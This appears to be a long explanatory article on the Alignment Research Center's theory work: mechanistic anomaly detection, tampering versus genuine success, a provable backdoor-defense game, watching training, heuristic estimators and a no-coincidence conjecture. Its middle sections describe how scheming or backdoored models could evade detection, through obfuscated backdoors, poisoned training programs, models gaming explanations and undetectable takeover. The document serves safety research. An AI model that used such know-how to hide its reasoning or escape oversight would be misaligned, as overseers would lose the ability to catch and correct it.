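If nobody can find a discriminator, a developer with a dangerous model is no better off than if none existed. But a case where a discriminator exists and nobody can find it is a weaker counterexample than a case where none exists. Even if the breaker showed that every known method of getting from the Fermat test to a stronger one depends on special knowledge, the builder could still hope that somebody will find a general method. To rule that out, the breaker would have to show that every general method needs too much advice or too much computing.

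### Gliders, matchings and polynomials

Christiano looked at several other programs with two mechanisms. In one, f fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells in the middle of a 10,000 by 10,000 Game of Life grid, runs the game for a million steps, and outputs 1 if any cell on the right-hand edge is ever alive. Usually this is because a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, has formed in the square and reached the edge. A glider moves one cell every four steps, so it takes about 18,000 steps to cover the 4,500 cells between the square and the edge. Much more rarely, something else reaches the edge, such as a medium-weight spaceship, a larger pattern that travels horizontally or vertically.

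This is not a counterexample, because anyone who watches the grid can see which pattern arrives. The program has to compute every cell at every step, so reaching its answer always produces a record of the cause.

The determinant of a matrix is a better candidate. It is a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad − bc. Each term in the formula takes exactly one entry from each row and each column. If none of those entries is zero, the choice is called a perfect matching. For example, if the rows are workers, the columns are jobs and the non-zero entries show which jobs each worker can do, a perfect matching gives every worker a different job they can do.

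In Christiano's example, f fills a large grid mostly with zeros and outputs 1 if the determinant is zero. That can happen in two ways:

| | No matching | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the grid | (1, 2) and (0, 0) | (1, 2) and (3, 6) |
| Determinant | 1×0 − 2×0 = 0 | 1×6 − 2×3 = 0 |
| Rows after changing the non-zero entries | (4, 7) and (0, 0) | (1, 2) and (3, 5) |
| New determinant | 0 | −1 |

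In the first grid, the second worker can't do any job, so every term of the determinant is zero. In the second grid, matchings exist, but their terms happen to cancel. With the large numbers Christiano has in mind, such cancellations are extremely rare, as Carmichael numbers are. The last two rows of the table show the test that separates the two mechanisms, which is to keep the zeros, replace all the other entries with random numbers, and recalculate the determinant. It will still be zero if there is no matching, but almost certainly not if the terms had only happened to cancel.

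An efficient discriminator exists for the determinant as well, but the determinant also weakens one of the better arguments for ARC's conjecture, which is that it seems odd for a hidden structure to affect what a program does and yet be undetectable. A determinant depends on whether a matching exists, but a program can calculate it without finding a matching. Primality tests can likewise show that a number has factors without finding them. Structure can therefore affect an output while remaining implicit, although in these cases people have found another way to detect it.

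A commenter on the post thought he had a real counterexample involving polynomials such as x² − x. Suppose that x can only be 0 or 1, and that arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 2. Then x² − x is zero at both values of x, but it is not identically zero, meaning that its coefficients are not all zero. Let f output 1 for any polynomial that is not identically zero. According to the commenter, f can output 1 either because the polynomial is non-zero at some point, or because it is one of the rare polynomials, like x² − x, that are zero at every point but not identically zero.

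Calculating f is easy. Hu, van Melkebeek and Morgan (2024) explain that a simple, efficient random test is to pick a random point and check whether the polynomial is zero there. For this to work on x² − x, the test has to draw its points from a larger number system, such as one with four elements, in which some element w satisfies w² = w + 1, so w² − w is 1.

Telling the reader's two cases apart is hard. With 50 variables that can each be 0 or 1, there are more than a quadrillion points to check. The general problem is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

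The reader admitted that the example was not fully satisfying, because the question had to be turned around to fit. A more serious weakness is that f seems to have only one mechanism. In both cases, it outputs 1 because some coefficient is not zero, and a random point in a large enough number system shows this. We can also work out how often f outputs 1 without considering the small number system, since a random polynomial nearly always has a non-zero coefficient. That violates the third item on Christiano's list. If people still cared about the difference, they would face the problem of a shared explanation, where the distinction they care about does not affect the mechanism.

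Christiano considered whether primes might fail for a similar reason. Among other things, he was looking for a precise sense in which tampering and success are distinct mechanisms but primes and Carmichael numbers are not. The rule about p − 1 dividing n − 1 is a natural place to start, because it gives a single explanation for why both kinds of number pass. But it doesn't by itself predict how often numbers pass, which still requires counting primes. He asked more generally whether, when an explanation seems to have two separate cases, there is always either an efficient way to tell them apart or a better explanation that unites them. An answer would turn the conjecture from a list of examples into something close to a theorem.

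### How much the missing example is worth

Every clear case on Christiano's list has an efficient discriminator, which is some evidence that one always exists, though he doesn't think it is strong evidence. The conjecture covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory, physical systems that change over time and neural networks. He had never seen a claim much like it, and statements that sweeping are probably false. He guessed perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version is both true and enough to rule out tampering.

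He also thinks the vagueness of "distinct mechanisms" has protected the conjecture. If ARC could state the conjecture as a precise theorem, other people would have a better chance of finding an exception. As it is, anyone who wants to try must first spend a long time on what he calls vague philosophy. And when somebody does propose an example, it is tempting to redraw the categories so that it no longer counts. In the polynomial case, for example, there are good reasons to say that there is only one mechanism, but they rest on an informal judgement about which explanation of f is the simple one.

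### Would tampering ever look like this?

Several readers doubted that the Fermat test had much to do with alignment. One of them compared a Carmichael number to an unknown force that interferes with cameras and never leaves any trace in the data. An AI that had never seen this force could not learn about it, and the fix would be to observe the force and train on the new examples. This would be a gap in the AI's abilities, and an AI could hardly deliberately tamper by a method it doesn't know about.

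Christiano agreed that he wasn't worried about such a force. If the AI can't predict that a plan will make things look good, it has no reason to choose the plan. He is worried about a predictor that *correctly* predicts that things will look good, using the same laws it uses for everything else. A program that runs the Fermat test can predict that 561 will pass. If it draws numbers until one passes, it can end up with 561 without intending to deceive.

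This also limits what we can conclude from another reader's remark that keeping the diamond safe and fooling the cameras are different problems, and so honesty and deceit need very different knowledge. A planner that sets out to fool the cameras has to work out how, and a detector might detect this. But a planner that tries plans at random and keeps the ones with good forecasts doesn't have to solve either problem.

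The first reader objected that the predictor would have to be very strange. A simulation of physics follows events from cause to effect, so with good enough tools one could find the moment when the screen goes up. To resemble the Fermat test, the predictor would have to predict the footage correctly without ever distinguishing a screen from a diamond, much as one can raise a to the power n without using the factors of n. The reader thought it might even be possible to prove that no model capable enough to be dangerous could work this way.

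Christiano called his own example, the Fermat test, lame and "extremely unlike sensor tampering". In the Alignment Research Center post, he suggests that this is because being prime has little interesting internal structure and is more like a raw fact about the world, whereas people and diamonds have a great deal of structure. A predictor that gets thousands of details about them right, in many different situations, presumably models some of the mechanisms by which they work, and ARC might be able to show that this rules out cases like the Fermat test.

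That seems the most promising answer to the counterexample, but so far it is only an intuition. Christiano agreed with the reader that such a predictor would be bizarre and that people ought to be able to rule it out somehow. If they can't, he said, that would suggest a different source of misalignment from the kind he normally worries about.

### Fast models and slow models

Later work at ARC moved to a setting that avoids the question of what counts as a distinct mechanism. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post in Matolcsi's 2025 series, describes this setting. A trusted model, T, answers questions correctly but very slowly, using long written reasoning. Developers train a second model, U, to give the same answers much faster. U might be a schemer that answers well in training and then betrays its owners. The task, which ARC calls safe distillation, is to detect when U's answer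 differs from the one T would give, in about the time U takes to run.

The only remaining questions are whether a fast discriminator exists and whether anyone can construct it. Matolcsi thinks one could exist in principle, because U has learned to solve the same problems as T and so should contain enough information to predict T's answer. But he never understood how to use T to find where in U that information is. The vague plan was to look for parts of U that play the same role as parts of T.

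Matolcsi's worst case is chess. Let T be the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by considering every possible continuation of the game and would take an astronomically long time. Let U be a strong chess program that moves quickly. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine which parts of a neural network would correspond to parts of T's search, or how anyone would use them to catch U playing badly on purpose. He finds more realistic cases about as hopeless, because if T can search the internet or consult people, the explanation of why it agrees with U has to include facts about what is on the internet.

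In a 2026 reply to a reader under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano was more optimistic about chess. He argued that if someone uses an explanation of how a chess program wins to estimate the program's chance of winning from a given position, the estimate should fall when the program isn't trying, because trying is part of how it wins. ARC would never get an output such as "the model is not trying", but it wouldn't have to match the program's parts to those of a slower algorithm either. It would still need the explanation, and Christiano said that ARC can't yet produce a full one for even the simplest networks.

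The chess proposal also depends on an outcome, a win, that everyone can define regardless of what led to it. Christiano would handle a takeover in a similar way, by estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. This would miss a takeover that no investigation would uncover, the counterpart of a Carmichael number that passes every test anyone knows how to run. One could ask instead what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to questions like this would achieve most of what ARC wants, though the approach would be far from foolproof.

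ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the main goal since 2025 as understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. Progress towards that goal would help with explanations but would not by itself show that two mechanisms can always be distinguished.

The original difficulty returns at the last stage of ARC's plan, when someone has to specify the diamond. Christiano told another reader of *Returning to ARC* that ARC is starting with computations, where it can define exactly what it wants to predict, and will then move on to things people can observe. After that, it will have to refer to something hidden, roughly by defining the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain patterns in the observations. He has some ideas about why this should work, but calls them "far from a complete story".

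## Can a hidden flaw be provably undetectable?

The Fermat test is only an analogy for sensor tampering, and mathematicians have found a way around it. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) defines a game precisely enough to prove when a defender can and can't find a hidden flaw. One of its theorems is the closest ARC has to a proved hard case.

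A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger, and normally on almost everything else. An attacker might plant one by slipping altered examples into the training data. ARC studies backdoors because they resemble scheming, which it also calls deceptive alignment. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* matches them up roughly as follows:

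| Backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original model | A model that behaves well everywhere |
| Backdoored model | A model that behaves well only in training |
| Trigger | A sign that training is over |
| Attacker | The training process |

Ordinary training isn't trying to harm anyone, so treating it as an attacker is a worst-case assumption.

The cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed earlier that an attacker could plant a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from a clean one, even with full access to its weights. A developer therefore can't certify every finished model as free of backdoors. But it may be enough to check each input as it arrives, as MAD does, and catch any that sets off the backdoor.

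### The game

Each round of the game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows what test the defender will use, chooses a source of random inputs and an original function, f, which outputs 0 or 1. The function must belong to an agreed class, such as all circuits below a certain size.
2. The source produces a random input, x*, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function, f*, from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but the two functions may differ on at most a fraction ε of the inputs from the source.
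4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects what it has received.

The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one. It also wins if it receives a backdoored function that breaks the rule in step 3. Guessing wins at least half the time, so a useful test has to do better. A class of functions is "defendable" if the defender can use one test to win with high probability against every possible attacker.

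The defender sees a complete description of the function it has received and can run it on other inputs from the source. But it has no clean copy for comparison and no record of how the attacker made the function.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could find two functions that agree on nearly all inputs and choose an input where they differ as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender could only guess.

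The order of the steps also matters. Suppose each function is a lock that opens for exactly one code, and all codes are equally likely. The attacker chooses a lock before the trigger is drawn, so the trigger almost certainly doesn't open it. The backdoored lock must then be the one the trigger opens. The defender can reject whenever the code opens the lock, since a random code would almost never open a lock without a backdoor.

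If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original lock, they could choose the lock that the trigger opens, then make the backdoored lock open for some other random code. This would remove a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether the defender received the original lock or the backdoored one, the code that came with it would almost never open it, so the defender could only guess.

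### When the defender has unlimited computing power

Whether an unlimited defender can win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The class of locks has a VC dimension of 1 because any code opens some locks and not others, but no lock opens for two different codes.

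Intervals on a number line are slightly more flexible. Suppose a function outputs 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it. For the points 1 and 2, we can choose an interval that contains both, neither, or either one alone, which gives all four patterns. But no interval contains 1 and 3 without also containing 2, and the same problem arises for any three points. The VC dimension is therefore 2. For a neural network, it is similar to the number of parameters.

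Christiano and colleagues prove that an unlimited defender wins almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The defender can keep its chance of losing below 15dε, while the attacker can raise it to at least (d − 1)ε/2, capped at the 50% that comes from guessing. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, a good defender loses between about 0.05% and 1.5% of the time. If ε is instead one in 1,000, the defender can do almost no better than guess.

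For larger ε, the attacker can pick a pattern of answers at random, then flip the answer on the trigger. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and the class can produce every pattern of answers on them. The flipped pattern is also a random pattern, so the defender has no reason to suspect it.

If ε is one in a million, the defender can predict the original function's output on the suspicious input by running the function it received on about 200,000 random inputs and learning from the answers. At least four times in five, this sample contains none of the inputs the attacker altered. In those cases, a classic result in learning theory guarantees a prediction method that errs on average no more than about 0.5% of the time. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects it.

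At first, this seems encouraging for detecting deceptive models. The Alignment Research Center argues that if a deceptive model differed from an honest one on much more than 1/d of the training inputs, the differences would come up during training, which would remove the deception. An unlimited defender should therefore be able to win in the cases that survive training.

But ARC doubts that the voting strategy would work on deceptive models. In the game, a newly trained function is unlikely to reproduce the attacker's change, because the trigger is random. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its own careful reasoning about whether it is still in training. If training produced that reasoning once, it might do so again in a new model. Other ways of finding a more "normal" function may also favour a schemer, because goal-directed planning is such a general strategy.

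### When the defender has to be fast

The exact voting strategy also takes far too long to run, so Christiano and colleagues consider a defender that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The defender must also keep its chance of losing as low as anyone asks, though a lower chance may require more time and a smaller ε.

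A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and produce a rule that is probably almost right. Any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the fast learning algorithm to make its predictions and then hold the same vote.

The reverse isn't true. In a large collection of random functions, any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the original, and the defender wins by accepting everything. But a fast algorithm can't learn these functions, because the examples it has seen reveal almost nothing about a function's values on other inputs.

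This example is somewhat trivial, since the rules leave the attacker no way to add a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues fix this by allowing each function an exception at one input. The attacker can now add a backdoor, but the function's description lists the exception, so the defender only has to check whether the input is the one listed. Their proof assumes every program has access to a shared source of random answers. They conjecture that examples also exist among ordinary, quickly computable functions, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

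Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the tests applied to an input and reject it if there are too many.

For example, a tree with 1,000 leaves might have one that is reached only after 17 different questions. Only one input in 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, reaches that leaf. Even 1,000 leaves this rare would together account for less than 1% of inputs. A backdoor needs such a leaf because it is allowed to change the answer on only very few inputs. If the original and backdoored trees both reached their answers on the trigger after only a few questions, many other inputs would reach the same two leaves, and their answers would change too.

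Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the tree reaches its answer, without running the tree on any other input. It is much closer than the voting strategy to what ARC wants from MAD. ARC hopes that a test like this could identify the mechanism by which a deceptive model concludes that it is in training.

The same idea is harder to apply to logical formulas, which combine inputs using operations such as "and" and "or". A defender might check whether any operation receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input that defeats this check, because every combination at every operation is common on random inputs. An equivalent version of the formula has a part that is active almost only on the trigger, which makes the backdoor's mechanism recognisable there but not in the original.

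### When no fast defence exists

The defender may have no efficient way to undo such concealment in general circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns a string of 0s and 1s into an answer, and circuits can compute essentially anything a neural network can. A circuit has polynomial size if its number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if two cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast test can defend the class of polynomial-size circuits.

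One assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means that a fast program can rewrite any circuit, without changing what the circuit does, so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent circuits the program started from. Nobody has proved either assumption, but most cryptographers believe both, and such obfuscation follows from other assumptions that they have studied closely.

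The theorem holds because the defender can't predict the right answer on the trigger or tell that the backdoored circuit treats the trigger as an exception. The original function's answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and obfuscation hides the exception. Any fast test that did noticeably better than guessing would contradict one of the theorem's assumptions.

In this case, the two functions differ only on the trigger, which is one input in about 10³⁰ if the inputs are 100 bits long. The earlier theorem still applies, and ε is so much smaller than 1/d that a defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time. The information needed to detect the backdoor is therefore present, but no efficient algorithm can use it.

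That is the situation ARC feared when it asked whether an efficient discriminator always exists. The theorem means that no single fast test detects every backdoor in every circuit, though some backdoors may still be detectable. A method that has to work in the worst case can't ignore the backdoors that a fast test misses.

The random trigger doesn't weaken this result, because an attacker who could choose the trigger would be at least as hard to defend against. A stronger objection is that the attacker can deliberately build any function in the class, while a deceptive model has to arise from training. ARC agrees that training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the proof's construction. But it thinks training could easily produce a model that is obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still can't understand most of what happens inside trained networks.

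### Watching the model form

ARC's main reply is that the defender in the game has too little information, since it could easily recognise the trigger if it had the secret key. Hilton (2024) called this a "silver lining" in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk about the research. He suggested examining the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor is inserted.

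Mike Winer, who wrote the Alignment Research Center's 2026 *Mike's-Eye* overview, describes watching training as a central part of ARC's plan. If someone could obfuscate a model's weights, he writes, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to record each new structure as it forms during training, then turn the record into "advice" for an algorithm that estimates how the model will behave.

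Winer gives the example of a model learning that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If the advice gains this fact when the model does, the estimated risk of catastrophe should rise when the model plans to use the chemicals, even if no human knows they are harmful. He thinks extracting all such facts from the finished model would be completely infeasible, but that extracting them from the training process "seems likely" to be possible. When people ask whether ARC is in effect training a second model that is inherently honest, he replies that this is very loosely correct.

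Like Christiano's argument about obfuscated programs, this reply assumes that the developer controls the training and so has the data, the starting weights and every update. The theorem rules out any worst-case method that examines only the finished model, but not ARC's plan.

### What would defeat the reply?

A record of training may be much less useful than a secret key. The attacker in the proof chooses a key, so a record of the attacker's work would contain it in plain form. Gradient descent doesn't choose a key, and the record of a training run contains an enormous number of small changes to the weights that someone still has to interpret. ARC's reply succeeds only if each important structure is easier to identify while it is forming than in the finished model.

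ARC's argument for this is that a search that finds a model through many small changes might also find an explanation through equally small changes, with a similar amount of computation. This is plausible if the structure develops gradually and the search can detect when an explanation has improved, but neither condition is certain. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it as advice.

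The reply could fail if someone obfuscated the flaw before training began. Suppose an outsider publishes an obfuscated program with a backdoor, and a model learns to run the program because it is useful. The outsider keeps the key, so it never appears in the training record. The developer could see the model learn the program but might have no efficient way to discover what the program does when triggered.

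Winer's account allows for this problem. He accepts learning about the outside world from samples because nature, unlike a model's weights, hasn't been optimised to fool anyone, but he makes an exception for "fears of data poisoning". ARC might also reply that the model doesn't know about the backdoor either, so this isn't a failure to elicit its knowledge, but the vault's owner could still lose the diamond. A developer could keep unexplained programs out of the training data, but the method's safety would then depend on doing so reliably.

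A capable model might also try to hide its own reasoning. A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked why a model that games tests of its behaviour wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano replied that a model can make its behaviour look the same as an honest model's throughout training, but that an explanation should reveal how it is thinking and whether this would lead to bad behaviour later. He said ARC would still have to check its methods against a scheming model that was trying to score well.

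If such a model invented a secret key, the key would have to appear in its calculations at some point. To find it, the observer might need to examine what the model computes on its training inputs as well as how its weights change. ARC's plan to train models against its own estimates could make this harder, because training would reward a model for any dangerous structure that the estimate missed.

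Missing records are a more practical problem. A developer who starts with somebody else's finished model is in the same position as the defender in the game, unless the original developer kept and shared the necessary records. Another reader of *Returning to ARC* asked whether the approach extends to AIs that keep learning after release. The same reasoning suggests that the observer would have to keep watching them. But these cases don't show that the approach is impossible, since a developer could train a new model and record everything.

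It would be much more damaging to ARC's approach if ordinary training on trustworthy data produced a dangerous model, and no efficient algorithm could find the danger even with a complete record of training. The builder couldn't ask for the missing key, because nobody would ever have had one.

The Alignment Research Center has suggested a version of the game that would test this, in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation. To win, the attacker would have to produce an obfuscated backdoor without ever revealing the information that exposes it. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether seeing how the function was made would be enough to make defence feasible. The center also suggests limiting the attacker's computing power or requiring the original function to come from training on a dataset.

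## What if a behaviour has no explanation at all?

An attacker who holds the key to an obfuscated backdoor could explain it, but a behaviour with no explanation at all would be a bigger problem for ARC. Suppose the vault's predictor forecast a safe diamond in every trusted case only because billions of unrelated calculations happened to come out that way. MAD would then have no explanation to check a new forecast against.

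ARC is betting that this doesn't happen. Its reasons come from mathematics, where people often have good grounds for believing things they can't prove.

### How an argument changes an estimate

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. They presume independence, which means they treat things as unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

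One of their examples is Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Let n be 4, and let 6 be the larger number on the left. Then 6⁴ + b⁴ lies somewhere in the 1,296 numbers above 6⁴. Six of those numbers have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, and only one, 7⁴ = 2,401, is a fourth power. If the two properties are unrelated, the chance of a match is 6 in 1,296, or about 0.5%. Adding up the chances for every possible value of a gives 2.8%. Further arguments then move the estimate up and down:

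| Argument | Estimated chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution |
|---|---|
| Treat sums and fourth powers as unrelated | 2.8% |
| 7⁴ − 6⁴ is 1,105, which is not a fourth power, so a = 6 gives no solution | 2.3% |
| Any solution whose numbers share a factor comes from a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Sums and fourth powers are both more common at the lower end of each range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers always leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

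Checking more small cases soon makes a solution very unlikely.

For cubes, the same method is badly wrong at first. It predicts infinitely many solutions, with about three among the numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time. The real explanation starts with a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This argument lowers the estimated chance that a solution exists from 100% to zero.

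Christiano and colleagues want a program that handles such arguments by fixed rules, as a proof checker handles proofs. They call it a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns a best guess, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). A proof checker has no opinion until it receives a valid proof, but an estimator always gives an answer. They propose six properties that a good one should have:

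1. Its guess for a constant is that constant.
2. Its guess for aX + bY is a times its guess for X plus b times its guess for Y.
3. If someone can prove that X is not negative, there is an argument that keeps the guess for X from being negative, whatever other arguments it receives.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
6. If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, its guess for XY is its guess for X times its guess for Y.

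The Alignment Research Center knew of no estimator with all six properties. Its best attempt, which tracks selected correlations through a circuit, often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

ARC's researchers don't require every valid argument to improve the guess. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the guess for their sum is 0. Proving that A is 1 raises the guess to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the new guess is further off than the old one. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead can usually succeed. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

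### Does everything happen for a reason?

Suppose there were no twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) beyond some enormous number, even though the usual heuristic argument predicts infinitely many. Christiano and colleagues ask whether there would have to be a further argument that everyone had overlooked and that would make their absence plausible.

They call an estimator sound if it never permanently dismisses a true statement. Whenever arguments push a true statement's probability towards zero, a further argument must be able to bring it back up. An estimator could meet this condition trivially, for example by always believing the longest argument. But if a sound estimator worked only by reasoning from the structure of a problem, they would summarise the result as "everything happens for a reason".

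The length of the reason matters too. If a circuit outputs 1 on every possible input of n bits, someone can prove this by checking all 2ⁿ inputs. Christiano and colleagues count that as an explanation, but a bad one, because it replaces one surprising fact with 2ⁿ steps that each happened to work out. They suggest scoring an explanation π of a behaviour φ roughly by

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|,

where |π| is the explanation's length. A good explanation makes the behaviour much less surprising without being very long itself. What would hurt ARC is a striking behaviour for which every explanation is about as bad as the exhaustive check.

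Christiano and colleagues' evidence that behaviours without explanations are rare comes from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. A heuristic argument for this starts from the expectation that primes and their powers, taken together, split evenly between the two remainders. The square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes should lean towards 3. Christiano and colleagues believe that it took many decades for anyone to recognise this argument. A proof still depends on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the primes.

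They also sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, since without a formal standard they might accept arguments because they already believe the conclusions.

The Alignment Research Center's best candidate for something with no explanation is the statement that a strong system of axioms never leads to a contradiction. Its researchers find it hard to tell whether such statements have explanations without a more precise definition of "explanation".

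### Gowers's principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers reached a similar view in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), which considers the digits of π. Mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in the long run, but nobody has even proved that the digits don't all become 0s and 1s after some point. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a clear bias within the first million digits. People have calculated 62.8 trillion digits without seeing any pattern.

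He also gives an example of an apparent coincidence that does have a reason. e raised to the power π√163 is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is almost a whole number. Advanced number theory gives a natural way to write it as a sum whose first two terms are 640,320³ and 744, and whose remaining terms are all extremely small.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman quotes the general no-coincidence principle: "If an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics ..." The reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

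Gowers applies his reasoning only to statements that are sufficiently natural, which roughly means that people can formulate them without using arbitrary constants. A statement about a trained network depends on billions of specific weights, so it is far from natural in this sense. ARC needs a version of the principle that covers such statements too.

### The conjecture about random circuits

Neyman's post proposes a version precise enough to be true or false. It concerns reversible circuits, in which no two inputs give the same output. Each circuit takes and returns a string of 3n bits, so it shuffles all the possible strings. To make a random circuit, ARC suggests n² layers of n gates, with the wires between layers connected at random. Each gate takes three bits and shuffles their eight possible values in one of 8! = 40,320 ways.

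A circuit C has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a verifier, V, that runs in polynomial time. V receives the circuit and an "advice string", π, then accepts or rejects. It must meet two conditions:

1. For every circuit with property P, V accepts at least one advice string whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit.
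2. For 99% of random circuits, V accepts no such string.

The advice plays the part of the explanation. It points out whatever structure makes P plausible, and V checks it.

We can estimate how unlikely P is by treating a random circuit as a completely random shuffle. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of giving an output that does too. If we treat these outputs as independent, the chance that every one of them avoids it is

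(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ), or roughly e^(−2ⁿ).

| n | Bits in the string | Inputs ending in n zeros | Chance that one output avoids n zeros | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 in 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 3/4 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 7/8 | about 1 in 5,100 |
| 4 | 12 | 256 | 15/16 | about 1 in 15 million |
| 5 | 15 | 1,024 | 31/32 | about 1 in 130 trillion |

At n = 20, the chance is 1 in a number with about 455,000 digits. The number of circuits that ARC's recipe can produce at that size has only about 70,000 digits. Even someone who could check them all shouldn't expect to find one that has property P by luck.

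Some circuits do have property P, however. If a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in n zeros always gives an output ending in n ones. The advice string only has to record this fact. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some structure that a short string can describe, even if that structure is much harder to see.

In one of the simpler versions ARC tried first, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. This didn't work because many kinds of random circuit nearly always give the same answer anyway. The verifier also wouldn't have needed any advice, since it could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it always got 1.

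### Why the verifier may make mistakes

A single input that breaks the rule shows that a circuit lacks property P, and anyone can check it quickly, but showing that a circuit has P requires ruling out all 2²ⁿ inputs. If the conjecture required V never to make a mistake, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean that if there is a short, easily checked proof whenever something exists, there is also one whenever it doesn't. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, and so does ARC.

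The 99% condition makes the verifier's job easier. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. There are only 2ⁿ different scrambled parts to consider, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. There may be no further explanation of why some of these circuits have the property and others don't. V has to accept all those that do, so the advice "the first n bits never change" should be enough. V will then wrongly accept many of the other 63%. The 99% condition allows this because hardly any random circuits leave their first n bits unchanged.

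V therefore only has to detect some structure that could give a circuit the property and that random circuits almost never have, without establishing that the circuit has the property. It could even begin by counting the different kinds of gate and accepting any circuit with very unusual proportions.

When readers asked why ARC had chosen 99%, ARC replied in the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle* that the figure was a lazy way to state a bold conjecture without working out the details. ARC suspects that V could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a later post by one of these readers, argues that under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Someone trying to refute the conjecture could therefore try to disprove a stronger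 form, which would show that either the weaker form or the assumption is false.

### What would refute it

A single unexplained circuit would not refute the conjecture, because someone could build a verifier to recognise it. A refutation has to show that every polynomial-time verifier fails, whatever the polynomial limit on the length of the advice. A verifier can fail by accepting some advice for more than 1% of random circuits, or by missing some circuits with property P at arbitrarily large sizes.

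One reader thought no proven counterexample could exist, because showing that a family of circuits breaks the conjecture requires proving that they all have property P, and a verifier could accept that proof as the advice. ARC replied that this only rules out constructive refutations, since someone might still prove that each verifier misses some circuit without being able to identify the circuit.

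ARC doesn't expect a proof of the conjecture either. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably impossible to prove or disprove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. He still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that seems to work.

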